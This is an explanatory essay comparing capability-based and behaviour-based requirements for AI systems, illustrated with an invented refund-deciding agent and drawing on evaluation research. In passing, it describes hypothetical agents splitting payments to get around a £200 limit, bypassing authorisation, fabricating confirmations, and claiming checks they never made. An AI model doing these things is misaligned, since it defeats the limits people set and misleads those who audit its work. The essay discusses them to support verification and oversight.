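# Capability-based and behaviour-based requirements for AI systems: what each can and cannot guarantee

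## What the two kinds of requirement say

A requirement on an AI system is a condition the system must meet before people rely on it. Capability-based requirements concern what the system is able to do. A hospital may insist that a translation system can render a Dutch discharge letter into English without losing a dosage, and a government may insist that a chatbot cannot help anyone make a nerve agent. Behaviour-based requirements concern what the system does, such as telling users that it is a machine or never sending patient records outside the hospital. A system can meet one kind of requirement while failing the other, although people confuse the two in ordinary speech ("it can't do that" often means only that it never has).

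*Pre-Requirement Specification Traceability*, a software engineering paper, reserves the word "requirement" for a statement formally recorded in a specification document. This convention is sensible because testers cannot check a system against a wish that nobody wrote down.

### An agent that decides refunds

In this invented example, an online shop wants an AI agent to decide refund requests. (An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools.) The agent reads the customer's message and photographs, looks up the order, and applies the shop's written refund policy. It then pays, refuses with a reason, or passes the case to staff. It decides requests up to £200 and refers larger ones to staff. Under the policy, customers have 30 days from delivery to return goods in working order and a year to claim for a fault. Clearance items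 qualify only if they are faulty.

The agent's *intended use* ("intended purpose" in EU law) is the shop's written statement of what the agent is for, including the users, tasks and conditions it covers. The *operating conditions* are the users, inputs, tools and surroundings for which a requirement has to hold. For the shop, these include an order database that is sometimes slow, the week after Christmas, and customers who write in English, some of them angry and a few of them lying. *Verification* means checking that the agent meets its stated requirements. *Validation* means checking that those requirements serve the need behind them. Suppose the shop requires an answer within one minute because slow replies annoy customers. An agent that refuses every request in ten seconds would pass verification on that requirement. Validation would show that the requirement is inadequate, because an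 agent can meet it and still annoy customers.

*Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (Peng, 2026) summarises Jackson's theory of requirements, in which $E, S \vdash R$. The requirement, R, describes a desired state of the world outside the machine. The specification, S, prescribes what the machine does at its boundary, where inputs arrive and outputs leave. R follows only from S together with E, the assumptions about the environment. The refund agent can therefore obey every rule at its boundary and still pay the wrong person if the warehouse has logged a false delivery date. By Jackson's standard, much of what AI developers call a behaviour requirement is a specification, though the looser term does no harm as long as somebody checks E.

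### The two formulas

Both kinds of requirement become clearer as statements about probability. A capability requirement has this form:

$$\Pr(\text{success on } t \mid \text{the system attempts } t \text{, with adequate elicitation}) \ge p \quad \text{for every task } t \text{ with } \mathrm{demand}(t) \le d$$

The *demand level* of a task is how much of the ability in question the task needs. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a system to show the best performance it is capable of, through better instructions, more time to reason, suitable tools or further training. For the refund agent the ability might be applying a written policy. A claim that turns on a single clause sits low on the scale. A clearance item that the customer calls faulty and the photograph shows to be merely scratched sits higher, because several clauses interact. With d set at claims where three clauses interact,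 and p at 0.95, the shop has something it can test. (Evaluators assign the levels with scoring rubrics and estimate the probabilities from test results.)

There is precedent for including a probability threshold in the definition of capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning in language models, classes a task as feasible for a model when the chance of a correct solution stays above zero by a fixed margin, which excludes lucky guesses. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021), a paper on automated planning, uses a stricter definition, under which a capability is realizable if, from every state that meets its preconditions, some sequence of actions achieves the result. Hardly any language model would meet this definition for any task, because it does not allow even a 5% failure rate.

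A behaviour requirement has a different shape:

$$\Pr_{\tau \sim D}(\tau \text{ obeys } \varphi) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

Here τ is a *trace*, the record of everything the agent did in one run. D is the distribution of runs that the operating conditions produce, φ is the rule, and ε is the share of violations the shop accepts. Let φ be "no payment without a qualifying order on record" and ε be 0.001. If the agent handles 50,000 requests a year, the requirement allows 50 bad payments, or at most £10,000 at £200 each. The choice of D matters as much as the choice of ε. Suppose another rule sends requests above £200 to staff, and only one request in 2,000 is that large. An agent that pays every one of these large requests still obeys the rule in 99.95% of all runs, so the shop should test this rule on runs drawn only from the large requests.

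The requirement allows some violations because developers expect a machine-learning model to make occasional mistakes, and so they measure its failure rate. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with conventional software, where a single output that breaks the specification is a bug. The conditions D also limit what the requirement guarantees, much as assumptions do in the "contracts" of systems engineering. *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinto, 2023) pairs each guarantee about a component with the assumptions under which it holds, and the guarantee lapses if those assumptions fail.

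The capability formula describes what happens if the system attempts the task under favourable conditions. The behaviour formula applies whether or not the system attempts the task, and under whatever conditions arise. Success at the task depends only on the result, while φ can also cover how the system reached it. For example, an agent that pays the correct £40 after reading a stranger's order history has succeeded at the task but may well have broken a rule.

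The two kinds of requirement also differ in how directly they can be checked. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that researchers observe only a system's behaviour, and form an impression of its capabilities by summarising that behaviour across many contexts. The evidence for both kinds of requirement is therefore a record of behaviour, but a claim about capability requires more inference from that record.

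### What it is for a model to be able to do something

The capability formula contains the phrase "the system attempts t", but it is unclear what would count as an attempt by a language model. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, borrow an answer from the philosophy of human ability. On their account, a model can do a thing if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds, across a range of suitable queries, when it "tries". Background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings and the surrounding software. A model "tries" to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. This definition applies whether or not the model has a will.

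To test whether a model is "trying", an evaluator changes the input. The output should change if the edit matters to the task and stay the same if it doesn't. Harding and Sharadin use the example of a model that gives 57 as the sum of 23 and 34 after being told to output 57 whatever the question. It still answers 57 when 23 is replaced with 24, so addition doesn't explain the answer. For the refund agent, an evaluator could change the delivery date of some working headphones from 10 days ago to 40, which should reverse the decision, and then replace "hi" with "good morning", which should not. The evaluator excludes outputs that fail the test and uses the success rate on the rest to decide whether the model has the ability, although the evidence is weak if very few outputs remain.

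*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026), a proposal for evaluating awareness in artificial systems, draws three features from this account: reliability, competence versus performance, and non-coincidence.

Requiring reliability rules out lucky successes. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model, UNIFORM, that picks every piece of text at random. It has a tiny chance of producing a flawless proof, but nobody would say it can prove theorems.

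The distinction between competence and performance means that someone can have an ability and still perform badly. A person who can spot a forged vase may still miss one in poor light. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, repeat this account, including the warning that a failed performance does not necessarily mean the ability is missing. They also want evaluators to report how they accessed the system and what settings, tools and computing budget they used, because small differences in these can change the result.

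Non-coincidence excludes success for the wrong reason. Harding and Sharadin cite an experiment by McCoy and colleagues (2019) on BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Three crude rules largely explained its scores. One was to accept a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT's performance degraded on examples built to defeat these rules. Similarly, a refund agent that approves any claim with a photograph attached would do well on a test set where honest customers happen to be the ones who send photographs.

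Harding and Sharadin admit that the test cannot separate two abilities that produce the same outputs in all conditions, and that for some tasks, such as translation, it is hard to find a change to the input that doesn't matter. They think some cases will require looking inside the model. The test is easier to apply to a refund policy, because the evaluator can tell from its clauses which facts ought to matter.

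### Floors, ceilings, duties and prohibitions

A requirement of either kind can demand something or forbid it, which gives four types. A *capability floor* is the lowest acceptable level of an ability, and a *capability ceiling* is the highest.

| | Demanded | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | **Floor:** the agent can apply the policy correctly, with probability at least 0.95, to claims where up to three clauses interact | **Ceiling:** the agent cannot find and exploit a flaw in the payment software |
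| Behaviour | **Duty:** the agent refers every request above £200 to staff | **Prohibition:** the agent never pays without a qualifying order on record |

A ceiling is not simply a floor with the inequality reversed. In Harding and Sharadin's account an ability needs only *some* set of background conditions in which the model reliably succeeds. The shop can therefore establish a floor by finding one arrangement that works, and then use that arrangement. Denying an ability means denying that any such arrangement exists:

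$$\Pr(\text{success on } t \mid \text{the system attempts } t \text{, with elicitation } e) \le q \quad \text{for every } e \text{, and every } t \text{ with } \mathrm{demand}(t) > d$$

"Every e" includes prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

The threshold changes as well. Harding and Sharadin note that for harmful abilities a single instance may be cause for concern, so the bar for "reliably" depends on the ability. For example, an agent that breaks into the payment software once in a thousand attempts is unreliable by any ordinary standard, but over 3,000 independent attempts its chance of succeeding at least once is $1 - 0.999^{3000}$, about 95%. A value of q that sounds strict may therefore be far too lenient for software that runs all day.

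A wide range of partial ability meets neither a floor nor a ceiling. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between claims that an ability is completely absent, partially present or robustly present. An agent that finds payment flaws one time in five is too unreliable to meet any sensible floor for security work, but still capable enough to fail the ceiling.

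An agent that does nothing obeys every prohibition. If the shop writes down only what the agent must not do, the agent's safest way to comply is to pass every case to staff. The shop therefore also needs at least one duty, which requires the agent to decide ordinary cases.

### A payment limit is a permission

Suppose the shop's engineers set the payment tool to reject any refund above £200. The limit narrows the agent's *permission*, meaning the access that somebody has granted it, but does not change its ability. The agent can still compose a correct instruction to pay £500, but the tool will reject it. An engineer could delete the limit in a minute, and the agent would start making £500 payments without any further training.

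The distinction matters because an agent can use its remaining abilities to get around a missing permission. If the tool checks each payment separately, the agent could pay out £510 in three payments of £170. It might also persuade a member of staff to approve the refund by hand. The protection the limit gives depends on how many such routes exist and whether the agent can find them.

This way of drawing the line around "the agent" is partly a matter of convenience. Harding and Sharadin treat the bare model as the thing that has abilities and the software around it as background conditions, but they call the choice largely conventional and suggest that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may count as part of the model. By that convention, a shop that never runs the agent without the limit could say that the whole system cannot pay £500 in one go. The interim international report likewise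 describes capabilities as shaped by the tools and resources a system can access. Both usages are coherent, but it is a mistake to apply a claim about the whole system to the model inside it, which the supplier may be selling to another shop with no limit.

### Which inferences hold

A system that does something reliably in given conditions shows that it can do it in those conditions, though not necessarily in others. If the refund agent decides correctly in 99% of runs drawn from the shop's real traffic, and does so by applying the policy, then the shop's current setup is an arrangement in which it reliably succeeds. Harding and Sharadin distinguish generic abilities from those specific to one deployment. A model that has memorised the answer to every query it will ever receive has only the specific ability, which may be enough for a shop as long as its catalogue stays the same.

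We can also safely infer that a behaviour will be missing if it requires an ability the agent lacks. An agent that cannot tell forged receipts from genuine ones will not reliably refuse the forged and pay the genuine. It could refuse every forged receipt by refusing all receipts, but that doesn't require telling them apart. Because "cannot" is defined by a threshold, the inference shows only that the behaviour will be rare, with a frequency of at most q per attempt.

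An agent that meets a capability ceiling also complies, up to q, with prohibitions on anything that needs that ability. If an agent reliably performs a duty, that is evidence that it meets the matching capability floor. But complying with a prohibition does not show that an agent meets the ceiling, and meeting a floor does not show that it will perform the duty.

A system that is able to follow a rule may still break it. For example, the agent might apply the 30-day rule perfectly in every test, but in use refuse a customer who returns working headphones on day 45, then issue the refund after three furious messages. Asked afterwards to check the decision, it might cite the right clause and call the payment a mistake. The agent was able to apply the rule throughout, but it tended to give way under pressure. This is a *propensity*, a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way when the system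 could behave otherwise. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives evidence that the distinction is more than a matter of wording, since its predictions of how well AI systems perform improve when they include propensities as well as capabilities.

The fact that a system does not do something also doesn't show that it cannot. The best-known counterexample is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Harding and Sharadin interpret jailbreaks as changing what brings out the ability, while leaving the ability itself unchanged. Benign cases are also common. The interim international report mentions that people have often found new ways to draw out a model's abilities after its release, for instance by prompting it to "think step-by-step". The refund agent may go a year without splitting a large refund into small ones only because no customer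 suggested it.

### How other writers use the words

The terms have no settled meanings. If a shop asks suppliers for an agent with "refund capability", one could offer an agent that makes good decisions, another an agent with a record of following rules, and a third an agent with a payment credential. Each supplier could cite a paper that supports its interpretation.

Some writers pair the two ideas in roughly the way described above. Pinto, writing about machines under software control, defines a capability as a potential to realise a behaviour or reach a state, and lists an "expected behavior" with each one. A vehicle's capability to drive somewhere, for example, requires a map, a goal and knowledge of the vehicle's own state, and its expected behaviour is a collision-free path to the goal. Researchers who evaluate AI models more often contrast capability with propensity. *A Battery for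 AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capabilities as what a subject can do and propensities as what it tends to do, and cites the EU's code of practice for AI among the sources that recommend considering both. Propensity is close to behaviour but not the same, because what an agent does in a given run also depends on its abilities and on who is writing to it.

Other papers use "capability" to describe a model's behaviour. Yang and colleagues define it as a fine-grained specification of the behaviours expected of a model, such as recognising pedestrians in wheelchairs, which they score by failure rate. Ball (2025), in *CAPE*, goes further and defines capability as the reliable satisfaction of explicit requirements, keeping "intelligence" for the power to solve open-ended problems. Ball breaks "good customer service" into rules, such as a duty to acknowledge the customer's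 issue before offering solutions and a prohibition on promising a timeline without checking availability. A model that could follow these rules but doesn't would have the capability in Harding and Sharadin's sense but not in Ball's.

In computer security, "capability" tends to mean access. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, count access to files, credentials and the network among the capabilities that add-on packages bring to an agent. They then define a package's "behavior" as a set of capabilities, so the two words mean nearly the same thing. In product design, Peng uses "capability" for a function that software offers its human users, such as exporting a video. *Pre-Requirement Specification Traceability* uses it for the functions that analysts want from a system after they have studied the users' needs but before they write any requirements.

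A reader can usually tell what a claim means by asking what would make it false. If revoking a password would make it false, the claim is about access. If poor performance under ordinary conditions would, the claim is about behaviour, whatever term the paper uses. A claim about ability is false only if the system keeps failing after people have tried hard to help it succeed.

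## The case for stating requirements as abilities

The shop cannot test the refund agent on requests that customers have not written yet, so it has to test the agent on other requests and predict how it will handle future ones. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that all evaluation works this way. Anyone who calls a system fit for purpose is predicting that it will do acceptably well on future tasks. Universities likewise use admission tests because they expect the knowledge and work ethic behind a good result to carry over to a degree course.

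People who favour capability requirements think that abilities carry over to new tasks better than test scores do. The shop could ignore abilities and judge the agent by its results if it could test every kind of request in advance, but Burden explains that the number of test cases needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways in which tasks can vary. Suppose refund requests vary in ten respects (the type of goods, the days since delivery, the customer's mood and so on), each with five possible values. That makes $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, kinds of request, and the agent handles only 50,000 requests a year.

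### What a maze score leaves out

Burden distinguishes *performance-oriented* evaluation, which measures how well a system does on a particular test, from *capability-oriented* evaluation, which estimates the underlying properties of the system that cause differences in test results. In his example of a system that navigates mazes, a performance-oriented evaluator reports the percentage of test mazes the system solved, while a capability-oriented evaluator tries to report a property of the system itself, such as the largest maze it can reliably solve or how well it handles obstacles.

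The percentage of mazes a system solves is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the mazes are. A system that solves 80% of them may be good at hard mazes or mediocre at trivial ones. Two systems that both score 99% may differ a lot in ability if the test has too few hard mazes to separate them. The maximum size of maze a system can solve is more useful to somebody with a new maze, who can measure it and compare. This maximum also shouldn't change when the evaluator adds more large mazes to the test, although the percentage would drop.

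To get this extra information, the evaluator needs to know what makes a maze hard and has to infer the ability from results on tasks that usually call for several abilities at once. Burden treats abilities as hypothetical constructs, like gravity or intelligence, which scientists may use as long as they check that the construct predicts something. A test that is valid for one kind of subject can also be useless for another. For example, a dog would score zero on a written intelligence test, mostly because it can't read.

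The case for abilities also depends on an empirical claim, that a system fails more often as tasks become more demanding. Burden imagines that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could beat a world champion but lose to an amateur. No single level of chess ability would predict such a machine's results.

### Reading a floor off a curve

Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised exams, expresses this claim as an equation. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* gives its common two-parameter logistic form:

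$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

P is the chance of success, θ is the system's ability and b is the task's demand level. The *discrimination*, a, sets how sharply P falls as demand passes ability. With a = 1 and θ = 2, P is about 0.88 at demand 0, 0.50 at demand 2 and 0.27 at demand 3. When demand equals ability, P is 0.5 whatever a is, so "an ability of 2" means the system fails half the tasks at level 2.

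The equation makes Burden's point about scores easy to check. Suppose this system takes a test in which 80% of the questions are at demand 0 and 20% at demand 3. It should score about 76%. If the examiner reverses the proportions, the same system should score about 39%, even though its ability is still 2.

Now take the floor for the refund agent, a success rate of at least 0.95 on claims where up to three clauses of the policy interact, and suppose the shop's rubric puts the hardest of these at demand level 3. Rearranging the equation gives the ability the agent needs in order to succeed with probability p at demand d:

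$$\theta \ge d + \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For p = 0.95 the logarithm is about 2.94. An agent with a = 1 therefore needs an ability of 5.94 to meet the floor, nearly three levels above the claims it has to decide. An agent with a = 3 needs only 3.98. Three invented agents show the difference:

| Demand level | Agent A (θ = 2, a = 1) | Agent B (θ = 4, a = 1) | Agent C (θ = 4, a = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
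| 0 | 0.88 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | over 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

B and C have the same ability, but only C meets the floor. A shop that asked suppliers for "an ability of at least 4" would have to accept both. The shop should instead ask for a success rate at a stated demand level.

To draw the curve, the shop would sort past claims by demand level, run the agent on them, plot its success rate at each level and fit the equation to the points. Because the fitted curve always falls as demand rises, an agent that reaches 0.95 at level 3 also reaches it at every lower level, as required by the floor. The curve can also give a more precise estimate from limited data. If the agent decides 190 of 200 level-3 claims correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%. Results from neighbouring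 levels narrow that range, provided the equation fits the agent's results.

A fitted curve can hide failures concentrated in one kind of claim, because it gives the average success rate at each level, while the floor applies to every claim. If 5% of level-3 claims involve gift vouchers and the agent gets all of those wrong, it can still average 0.95 at that level. The shop therefore has to read through the failures as well.

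### Demand scales for general use

A shop can write its own rubric for refund policies, but a general-purpose model may face any task. Exam boards usually estimate the difficulty of a question from the results of many candidates. This works less well for AI, because the estimates shift whenever new models join the pool of candidates. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates a question's demands from the question alone.

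They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which rates a question from 0 to "5+" on one kind of demand. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability in the ordinary sense. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, where a model could have memorised it. *Volume* is the amount of work the question involves. Ten easy sums marked as a single exercise are harder to get right than one, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. Likewise, if the refund agent judges each item correctly 98% of the time, it will get a whole order of twelve items right only 78% of the time.

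Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. To check the ratings, they had five people rate a sample and settle their differences over several rounds. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and the group's averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions and plotted each model's success rate against the demand level on each scale. Most questions make several demands at once, so for each level of a demand such as scientific knowledge, they kept only the questions where no other demand was higher. They define ability as the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and averaged 62% accuracy on the questions used to calculate it. By their calculation, repeating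 the hardest of those questions 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

The same ratings show what existing benchmarks measure. One civil service exam benchmark is presented as a test of logical reasoning, but its questions also demand a lot on most of the other scales. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the project, says that a single model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the second is much harder. A supplier who advertises a high reasoning score may therefore have chosen an easier test.

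A profile of abilities can also explain failures. In an example by Zhou and colleagues, a system with four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a task that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail, because its second ability is two levels short. The shop could likewise rate each request as it arrives and send those beyond the agent's level to staff.

### How well demand levels predict success

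Zhou and colleagues tested how well they could predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly. For each language model, they trained a small statistical model to estimate the probability of a correct answer from the 18 demand ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. For comparison, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to make the same prediction from the text of the question.

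The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones. AUROC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. Calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted probability and the actual success rate.

| Withheld from training | AUROC, demand levels | AUROC, Llama | Calibration error, demand levels | Calibration error, Llama |
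|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.022 | 0.075 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.037 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings do no better than the Llama predictor at separating successes from failures. On new tasks they do slightly better, and the gap grows when the benchmark is also new. The ratings are much better calibrated throughout, and calibration matters more to a shop that wants to know whether the success rate is 0.95 or 0.85. The usual alternative, a model's average accuracy, gives every question the same probability and so has an AUROC of 0.5.

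This is good evidence that demand levels predict success on tasks nobody has tried. It is weaker evidence for the simple curve, since the predictor combined all 19 numbers and could learn any pattern in them. The predictions worsened most for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think predictions get worse on new material mainly because their own questions lack variety and cover only some combinations of demands. They also had too few very hard questions for the strongest models, and they propose a second set of rubrics for anything now rated 5+. The shortage of hard questions matters more now because developers have since released much stronger models.

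The refund agent's work is also quite different from what they tested. Their questions are all text, few involve interaction, and only about 300 require much modelling of other minds, which an agent needs when a customer may be lying. On the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence invites people to add dimensions and apply the rubrics to new benchmarks. A shop could therefore rate its own requests, but it would have to check for itself whether the ratings predict performance.

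*Nature* published the work in 2026. Microsoft's summary reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 preprint, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks. An AUROC is not a percentage of correct predictions, so readers should be careful about quoting the 88% as a success rate. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, also from 2026, extends the rubric method to propensities, with a different model, GPT-4.1, as the rater. This suggests that the method can be extended, but it is not an independent replication because the two papers share some authors.

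### Scores need a theory

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, object that a score counts as evidence of ability only if the evaluator has a theory of what the ability is and how it produces answers. Most evaluators report an average without stating a theory, but averaging implies one, in which all questions are equally informative and errors are random noise unrelated to ability. Item response theory drops the first assumption. Other theories from educational testing divide ability into skills. In one of them, a candidate who lacks any of the skills a question requires can answer it correctly only by guessing.

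To show that the choice matters, Jo and Wilson gave seven small open models eight tasks, such as deciding which of two words comes first alphabetically or which of two sentences is sarcastic. They worded each question in 20 ways and analysed the answers under four theories.

The average score and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, but they sometimes gave different results for how good a model was. One Qwen model was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at checking whether any of five words belonged to a category. Item response theory gave it a lower ability for sarcasm because the sarcasm questions were easier.

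The two skill-based theories gave different explanations for why many models recommended films badly. One could attribute this only to weak social reasoning. The other could also attribute it to poor knowledge of the world, so it gave the models markedly higher ratings for social reasoning. The shop would face a similar problem if its agent kept refusing valid claims for cracked screens. The agent may be bad at applying the policy or unable to see the cracks, and a better image reader would help only with the second problem.

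Jo and Wilson also dispute that a language model's errors are random. Accuracy on a benchmark's original wording differed from average accuracy across rewordings by up to 15 percentage points, and which was higher depended on the model and the task. On questions about causation, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than a larger one on the original wording but lower across the rewordings. In a preliminary test of two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the gaps on film recommendations were smaller, up to about 8 points.

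They add this to the theory with a term for wording. In its simplest form, the observed result on question i is

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + \epsilon_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability on the question, $s(x_i)$ is the shift caused by the wording $x_i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. Repeating the question removes the noise and leaves the shift. Averaging over many wordings removes the shift too, but only if the wordings resemble those that people naturally use, and benchmark designers can't observe the full range of those. The shop is luckier, because it has thousands of real messages from customers.

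The objection seems right, but it doesn't rule out capability requirements. Burden already accepts that evaluators must validate the abilities they postulate, and Zhou and colleagues publish their rubrics and test them by prediction. Jo and Wilson show that theories disagree, but they don't test which theory best predicts results on new tasks. A buyer could often settle the disagreement with such a test. Jo and Wilson agree that success in real use is the final test, though they warn that an unclear inference can hide the ways a system fails.

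Their remedy is an Evaluation Card, on which evaluators would state what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, and which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed. They would also report whether the conclusion still holds under another plausible theory. At the moment, a supplier can tell the shop that its agent scores 94% on a refund benchmark without explaining the figure. With a card, the shop might learn that the 94% is a plain average, that the test used one wording per question, and that nobody checked the conclusion under another theory.

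The shop's card might define success as the decision an experienced member of staff would make, and demand as the number of interacting clauses. It would record that the shop averaged over customers' real wordings and kept the model's settings fixed. The shop could analyse claims with photographs separately, in case errors come from misreading the images rather than from poor judgement. Carro and colleagues would add the exact version of the model and whether anyone has fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular purpose). If the supplier switches to a new version, the shop must redraw the curve.

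### What a met floor supports

Once the agent meets its floor, the shop knows the agent can correctly decide claims up to level 3, at least under the settings it tested. That knowledge can still apply after a policy change. If the shop extends its returns period from 30 days to 45, some of the old test answers become wrong, but the claims are no harder to decide, so the agent should still meet the floor. A record of past decisions under the old policy would be less useful.

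The shop can't predict from the floor how the agent will act, because the success rate applies only to claims the agent attempts, and the equation has no term for how often it attempts them. An agent that passes 40% of level-3 claims to staff and succeeds on 95% of the rest decides only 57% of all level-3 claims correctly, and measuring θ more precisely would not reveal the problem.

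## The case for stating requirements as behaviours

People who favour behaviour requirements argue that a system helps or harms people through what it does, so requirements should name what it does. A customer with a valid £40 claim who gets nothing has lost £40, whether the agent misunderstood the refund policy or understood it and ignored it. Under this approach, the shop could require the agent to decide at least 90% of level-3 claims itself. An agent that passed 40% of them to staff would then fail, however able it was.

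*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline refused to pay because its policy ruled out refunds after travel. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and ordered it to pay damages. The chatbot may have been able to state the policy correctly, but that ability would not have helped the customer.

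Conduct can also be easier to check than ability. A log can show that the agent paid £40 without opening the order, and checking this doesn't require the theory that Jo and Wilson want behind every score. Engineers of conventional software write specifications as conditions on sequences of inputs and outputs, then check a model of the software against them, as Sifakis, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks*. Engineers have no such model for AI systems, so they must rely on statistical testing. Testers can still count violations, even if they cannot explain them. Sifakis and colleagues add that for systems that handle language, nobody can build an objective check of whether an output is correct. This difficulty is much smaller for a requirement about payments and amounts than for one about politeness.

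### From a rule to a verdict

Evaluators often check whether a model's output is correct. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that for an agent, they must check whether it behaved correctly over time and within its constraints. The shop can do this by turning each rule into a condition that a trace either meets or breaks. Two of its rules, for example, require the agent to check the order before paying and to refer every claim above the £200 limit.

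$$\textbf{Look-up rule:}\quad \mathrm{pay}(o) \text{ at step } t \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{lookup}(o) \text{ at some step } s < t, \quad \text{for every order } o$$

$$\textbf{Referral rule:}\quad \mathrm{amount}(r) > £200 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{refer}(r) \text{ at some step, and } \mathrm{pay}(r) \text{ at none}, \quad \text{for every request } r$$

A short program can apply both conditions. Suppose the agent reads a request about order 5512, looks up order 5521 by mistake, and pays £35 on order 5512. The trace contains a look-up followed by a payment, but it breaks the look-up rule because the two steps concern different orders. The customer may still have received the right amount.

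The program can enforce the look-up rule during the run by blocking any payment the agent attempts without having opened the order. It can't detect that the agent has failed to refer a claim until the run is over. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes a framework that uses one rule language both to score finished traces and to enforce rules during a run. The language is a form of temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. The checks are deterministic, so the same trace always gets the same verdict.

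*trajectory-judge* (2026), a paper on using language models to grade agents' traces, contains eight rules for an agent that handles refund requests at an online retailer. The agent must verify who the customer is, look up the order before judging it, and read the policy for the item. It must confirm eligibility before moving any money, refund exactly the authorised amount, and escalate the case if the customer isn't eligible. It must not use any value, such as an order number, that did not come from its goal or an earlier observation. It must also reply to the customer and assert only what its observations support. A program can check most of these rules from a log, but a person or another language model has to read the reply.

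Rules about the steps an agent takes matter because an agent can reach a good result through bad conduct. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term *corrupt success* for a task that an agent completes by breaking the procedure, for instance by bypassing authorisation or fabricating a confirmation. The paper reports such cases on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. A score based only on the outcome counts them as successes.

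*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the value of this kind of monitoring depends as much on what the log records as on what the rule language can express. If the shop's log shows that the agent opened an order but not which one, no program can apply the look-up rule. The entries should also come from the order database rather than the agent's own account, since an agent can claim to have checked an order that it never opened.

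Each trace either passes or fails, but the shop's requirement also limits the share of runs that fail. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes that the simplest temporal logics cannot express a rate over a period because they have no arithmetic. The shop therefore needs statistics as well as rules to check its requirement.

### Behavioural competencies in automated driving

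In automated driving, engineers specify how the car should behave under defined conditions, then derive requirements for its parts. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Engineers first collect what the law, technical standards and the public expect. They define the *operational design domain*, which is the roads, road users and other conditions the car has to handle. They then describe scenarios in that domain, specify how the car should behave in them, and derive the *behavioural competencies* it needs. From these, they set requirements for components, including any machine-learning models and their training data.

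Nolte and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical car on a straight inner-city road, where a pedestrian is about to step out from between two parked vehicles. The engineers analyse the danger as a behaviour, in which the car follows its lane too fast to slow down in time. At this stage they don't ask whether the cause would be an electrical fault, a poor sensor, a badly performing model or a gap in the specification. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users, whatever the cause.

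When the engineers do look for causes, they find that the specification omits hidden areas where a pedestrian might be. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium lists "responding to vulnerable road users" as a competency, and Nolte and colleagues extend it to road users the car cannot see. If a machine-learning model handles perception, its training data must then contain labelled hidden areas. Similarly, the shop could require its agent to ask for a new photograph whenever the old one is too blurred to judge. The agent's image reader would then have to recognise blur, and the test set would need blurred photographs.

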